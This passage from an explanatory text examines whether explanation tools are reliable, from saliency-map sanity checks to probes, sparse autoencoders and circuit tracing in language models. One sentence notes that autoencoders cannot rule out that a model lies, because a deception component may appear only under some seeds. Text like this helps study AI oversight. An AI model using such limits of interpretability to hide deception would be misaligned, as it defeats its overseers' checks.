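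*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) applied the idea to chest X-rays. Of eight methods, five failed the weight test on images of collapsed lungs and two failed it on images of pneumonia. The researchers also retrained the same network, then replaced it with one of a different architecture, and compared the maps. Most methods were less consistent than networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and all eight failed at least one of the study's criteria.

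Later work questioned what it means to pass or fail these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures in 2018 came from the choice of images and not from the methods. If only one object in a picture has any structure, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) found two further problems. Uninformative maps can score very well, because random noise also changes when the weights do. Randomising from the output down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, so their strong signals still reach the output and even a good explanation should change only partly.

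The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they compare trained networks that have learned different things.

Label shuffling is also useful for tables of patient data. An analyst can shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, compute the importances, and repeat this 100 times. If a feature's real score is no higher than many of its scores from shuffled outcomes, there is little reason to think the model learned anything from that feature. This would have been a better check on the Mongolian ranking than comparing two periods.

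### Stable and wrong

A model that can't represent a relationship will miss it in almost every sample. Suppose risk depends on the squared deviation from normal temperature, $x_1$, and a little on a second feature, $x_2$:

$$y = x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$$

Both features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The temperature term accounts for 89% of the variation in risk. An analyst fits a model that is linear in each feature to 10,000 cases. In about 95% of samples of this size, the slope for temperature lies between −0.06 and 0.06, and the slope for $x_2$ between 0.47 and 0.53. $x_2$ would rank first in practically every sample, and a bootstrap test would show an almost perfectly stable ranking. Collecting more cases would only bring the slope for temperature closer to zero.

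New seeds wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would a guaranteed ranking, because $x_2$ is the more important feature in the fitted model. The analyst would have to plot the data or use a model that can fit a curve to find the error.

### What instability does establish

Instability supports firmer conclusions than stability does, because one clear counterexample can refute a claim. If two runs of the explainer on the same model rank different features first, at most one of them is right about that model. If training with two random seeds produces equally accurate models that rank different features first, the analyst can't conclude from the data which feature is most important.

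An unstable feature can still be important. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information, and the training method keeps whichever has a slightly higher correlation with the outcome in the sample. Each test may rank first in half of the resamples and get no weight in the rest. A table of how often each test is selected would make both look unreliable, even though every model includes one of them. Scoring them as a pair would give a stable result.

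The knee study shows the value of this approach. Depressive symptoms ranked first in the logistic regression and fear of movement ranked first in the random forest, so the study can't establish which matters more. But when Xiong and colleagues removed all five psychological measures from the logistic regression, its AUC fell by 0.031 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.058). The interval is somewhat uncertain because they cross-validated on resampled data, where copies of one patient can be in both the training and test cases. The evidence that the psychological measures together helped predict another injury is still better than the evidence for any order among them.

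## Whether explanations of large models' internals depend on the tool

A doctor can read every coefficient of a small logistic regression, but nobody can make sense of a large language model by reading its billions of weights. To find out what drives the language model's output, researchers fit a second, simpler model to its internal activity and interpret that. The second model has its own model class, training sample and random seed, so its results may reflect those choices as well as the language model.

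A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new lists from the previous ones. These lists are the model's activations, and each is a point in a space that usually has thousands of dimensions. Three kinds of tool are common:

| Tool | What it learns to do | Needs labelled examples |
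|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predict a property of the text from an activation | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuild an activation from a few learned components | No |
| Replacement network | Imitate part of the language model with a few active components | No |

Researchers usually call the learned components "features" or "latents", but they aren't input variables like age or temperature.

### Probes and control tasks

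If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only a model's activations, the model seems to represent parts of speech. But a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task, so high accuracy may come from the probe's own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this and applied it to an early language model, ELMo. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about the language explains these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

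| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network learned meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer.

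That explanation points to a weakness of control tasks. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's random label, so accuracy on the control task depends partly on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would make the probe unselective, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy is to memorise words and ignore context.

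Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUCs exceeded those of the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had detected more than position.

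*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even then, the model may not use the property. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for whether a sentence is a question and one for its length, and the later layers use only the first. A probe could recover the length perfectly, even though length has no effect on the output.

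### What each type of sparse autoencoder can find

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ of component strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

Each column of $D$ is one component's direction in the space of activations. Training makes the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping few components active. Ideally, each component then stands for one concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions published examples of such components for the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases.

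The main types differ in $g$, the rule that decides which components stay active. Suppose the encoder gives four components scores of 3, 1, 0.4 and −2:

| Type | Rule | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive scores | 3, 1, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Keep scores above a learned threshold, here 0.5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| TopK | Keep the $k$ highest scores, here one | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

Hindupur and colleagues show that each rule builds in an assumption about how the language model arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU component is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along a line, at 1, 2 and 3. A component active above 2.5 isolates the third, and one active below 1.5 isolates the first, but no single threshold isolates the second. A logistic regression with one slope for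 temperature can't fit a U-shaped risk for the same reason. With TopK, whether a component is active also depends on the values of the other components, which allows more flexible boundaries, but every input gets the same number of components even if some concepts need more than others.

They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored components by F1, which is 1 if a component is active in all of a concept's cases and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU components scored 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. A component would score 0.5 if, for example, it were active in every case of the concept and in twice as many cases of other concepts. In another test, the concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a concept's variation only when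 $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed a new type, SpaDE, which activates components according to an input's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of concept. On an image model's activations, its components were the best across ten classes of photograph and perfect for a few, such as French horns.

The artificial test favoured SpaDE because the researchers had built the clusters to break the other autoencoders' assumptions and had designed SpaDE to handle such clusters. They acknowledge that SpaDE could fail on concepts that distance doesn't separate. The image test is more realistic, but people chose its ten classes, and a component that matches French horns isn't necessarily one the image model uses. Still, the results establish that autoencoders trained on the same activations can miss different concepts.

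Some concepts don't correspond to a single component. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a tool can capture such a shape either with a few directions whose combinations contain the whole circle or with landmarks placed around it. A researcher might therefore find a few components that are active for every day, at different strengths, or one component for each day, and both descriptions could rebuild the same activations.

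### Different seeds and different components

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had 32,768 components. Paulo and Belrose compared them as follows:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between components, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
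2. Pair each component in one autoencoder with a different component in the other, so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Do this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's.
3. Count a component as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their components. Across nine seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's components had no match in any of the other eight autoencoders. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 components apiece shared only 30% of them.

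Many of the unmatched components had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for accuracy, against an average of 0.72. The component it was paired with in the other autoencoder had a different meaning and a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher could therefore find this component with one seed and miss it with another.

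The overlap also depended on the autoencoders' design and training. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added components and rose when they trained for longer. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found more than 90% of components shared between seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK and rebuilds activations with similar accuracy when few components are active. Allowing more active components in TopK improved its accuracy but made the components less stable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to improve stability by constraining the weights.

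Two autoencoders can have low overlap and still capture the same information. Suppose one has components along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and the other has components along $(2,-1,2)/3$, $(2,2,-1)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$. No similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so they share no components. But either set can express every point in the space if strengths can be negative. Real autoencoders don't allow negative strengths, and sparsity should favour whichever set needs fewer active components. The results from different seeds suggest that this preference is often too weak for training to produce the same set each time.

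Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the components the model "truly" uses. This weakens the hope that researchers could list everything a model represents and thereby establish that it never lies. If one autoencoder finds no component for deception, another trained with a different seed might.

### Random networks

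Tens of thousands of components are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from passages where it is active. They score each description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict where the component is active in new passages.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared. The description scores therefore failed what is in effect the weight-randomisation test from research on image explanations.

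The descriptions may have been accurate, because a random network still passes on which word it received, so a component in it can respond to the word "often". Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each component. In the trained networks, activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if the components were becoming more abstract, while most components in the random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that high description scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something extra from trained networks.

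Stability across seeds may be a better test here, since in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* it sharply separated autoencoders for a trained GPT-2 from those for a random one. Randomness in the autoencoder itself is a further concern. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that Korznikov and others found that baselines with random components matched trained autoencoders on description scores, probing and editing a model's behaviour.

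### Comparisons with simple baselines

If sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts a language model uses, their components should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, picked the components whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained baselines on the raw activations, including logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

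For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. When they added autoencoder probes to the baselines, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but the average test result got slightly worse. Autoencoder probes also had no overall advantage when examples were few, one answer was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts.

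One component shows why the last case was difficult. It was automatically described as "mentions of living rooms" and detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the component wasn't active on the French phrase. The component responded to something closer to an English expression than to the concept its description suggested.

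Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why earlier work had found a small advantage for autoencoders. That work combined each component's activity over all the tokens in a text. When they did the same, the autoencoder probe won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the baseline a good way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 tasks, so the changes may involve only a handful of tasks.

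*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a test of how well each method could control a model's answers. For 500 concepts, it measured how well each method detected the concept in a text and how well it could steer two Gemma-2 models into including it in their answers. A language model rated each steered answer on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency, and the combined score ran from 0 to 2.

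| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, component chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, component chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
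| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, subtracts the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tests.

Choosing components from labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the gap in detection came from poor descriptions of the components. But the components chosen from examples were no better at steering. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well.

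Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result on steering. When they used labelled examples both to choose and to describe components, autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This supports the view that AxBench had used the wrong components. It doesn't show an advantage over prompting, which scored well above LoRA in the original test. Their method also needs labels, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders is that they can be used without them.

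In a 2025 paper cited by *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Movva and others defend autoencoders for a narrower use, discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. The benchmarks by Kantamneni and Wu can't fully test this use because researchers had named every concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues did make one such discovery. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an autoencoder component that responded to punctuation separated the two, which led them to notice that ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often. They could also have found this flaw with ordinary logistic regression, but they found it with the autoencoder.

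### Replacement networks and circuits

A list of components doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, so researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. This is difficult partly because each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, a dense block in which a very large number of neurons contribute to every result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced these blocks with transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as the block and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

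Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) applied a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to an 18-layer language model. Each of the transcoder's components reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, whose links show the size of the direct effects between the prompt's tokens, the active components and the possible next tokens.

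The graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers need to know how closely that network follows the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The method also keeps the original's attention patterns fixed. These determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) reports that a replacement for the protein model ESM2 recovered 82% to 89% of the original's performance.

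The graphs fill the remaining gap with error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on that prompt. Adding the errors back always makes the total match the original, so the match isn't evidence for the graph. If much of the effect on the answer passes through error nodes, the graph leaves that part unexplained.

A replacement network can match every output of the original model and still misrepresent how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small logical network whose true circuit was known. A similar example has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $d$, each on or off. The first layer computes $c$, which is on if $a$ and $b$ are both on. The second layer computes $y$, which is on if $c$ and $d$ are both on. A faithful replacement has one component for each step, so both components are active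 when all three inputs are on.

A cross-layer transcoder can compute the same results with only one component active at a time. One component activates when all three inputs are on and writes both $c$ and $y$. Another activates when $a$ and $b$ are on and $d$ is off, and writes only $c$. The results are correct for every input, and the penalty on active components favours this version. But its graph has no link from $c$ to $y$, so it doesn't show that the original works in two steps.

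The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. In those cases, the explanation depends partly on the class of the fitted model, as it does with a random forest and a logistic regression.

### Testing explanations by intervention

The main difference from clinical data is that researchers can experiment on a language model. They can change one activation, run the remaining layers again and compare the outputs, whereas nobody can give a patient a temperature of 40.6 °C, keep everything else the same and see whether the patient survives. Researchers also have access to everything that affects the model's output, so no unrecorded factor can distort the result, as unrecorded intensive care did in the pneumonia data.

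In the example with three inputs, she could switch $c$ off inside the original network while $a$, $b$ and $d$ stay on. According to the misleading graph, $y$ should stay on, but it would go off. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for attribution graphs, lets users run this kind of test by setting components to any value and observing how the model's output changes.

Interventions have confirmed some claims about components. Kantamneni and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers used autoencoder circuits to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and switched off components to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Switching off components beat the baselines when there was little labelled data. In another study, however, holding components at fixed values removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than the baselines did. Jørgensen and Hansen also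 found that many of the components they selected produced the concept they were labelled with.

The AxBench results show why such tests are necessary. The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for steering the model towards it.

A successful intervention can still be hard to interpret. Pushing an activation far enough can take it outside the range that occurs in normal use, much as shuffling a feature's values can produce records of pregnant men. In AxBench, stronger pushes made the model's answers less relevant to the instructions with every steering method. The change may also have little to do with the component's supposed meaning, so researchers should compare it with the effect of random components. Korznikov found that random components matched trained ones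 at editing behaviour, which suggests that this comparison can change the conclusion.

A harder problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. Suppose a network should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, as in the two-coin example. Its four hidden units detect "at least one on", "both on", "only the first on" and "only the second on". The network adds the first, third and fourth units, subtracts the second, and answers yes if the total is above 0.5.

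| Units left in place | Neither input on | One on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "At least one" and "both" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only the first" and "only the second" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who switches off the last two units and finds that the network still gives the right answers may conclude that it computes "at least one, but not both". A second researcher who switches off the first two may conclude that it checks for each input alone. Both conclusions have experimental support. A third researcher who switches off one pair at a time could decide that neither pair matters, because the network works without either one. LOCO similarly gives low scores to two blood tests that carry the same information.

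Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found several valid explanations in every case. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and searched the network for it, several algorithms passed the causal test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

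In the example with four units, switching off both pairs together reveals that each is a backup for the other. Such a search is much harder in larger networks, because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Testing every combination in a circuit with 30 components would take more than a billion runs for each prompt.
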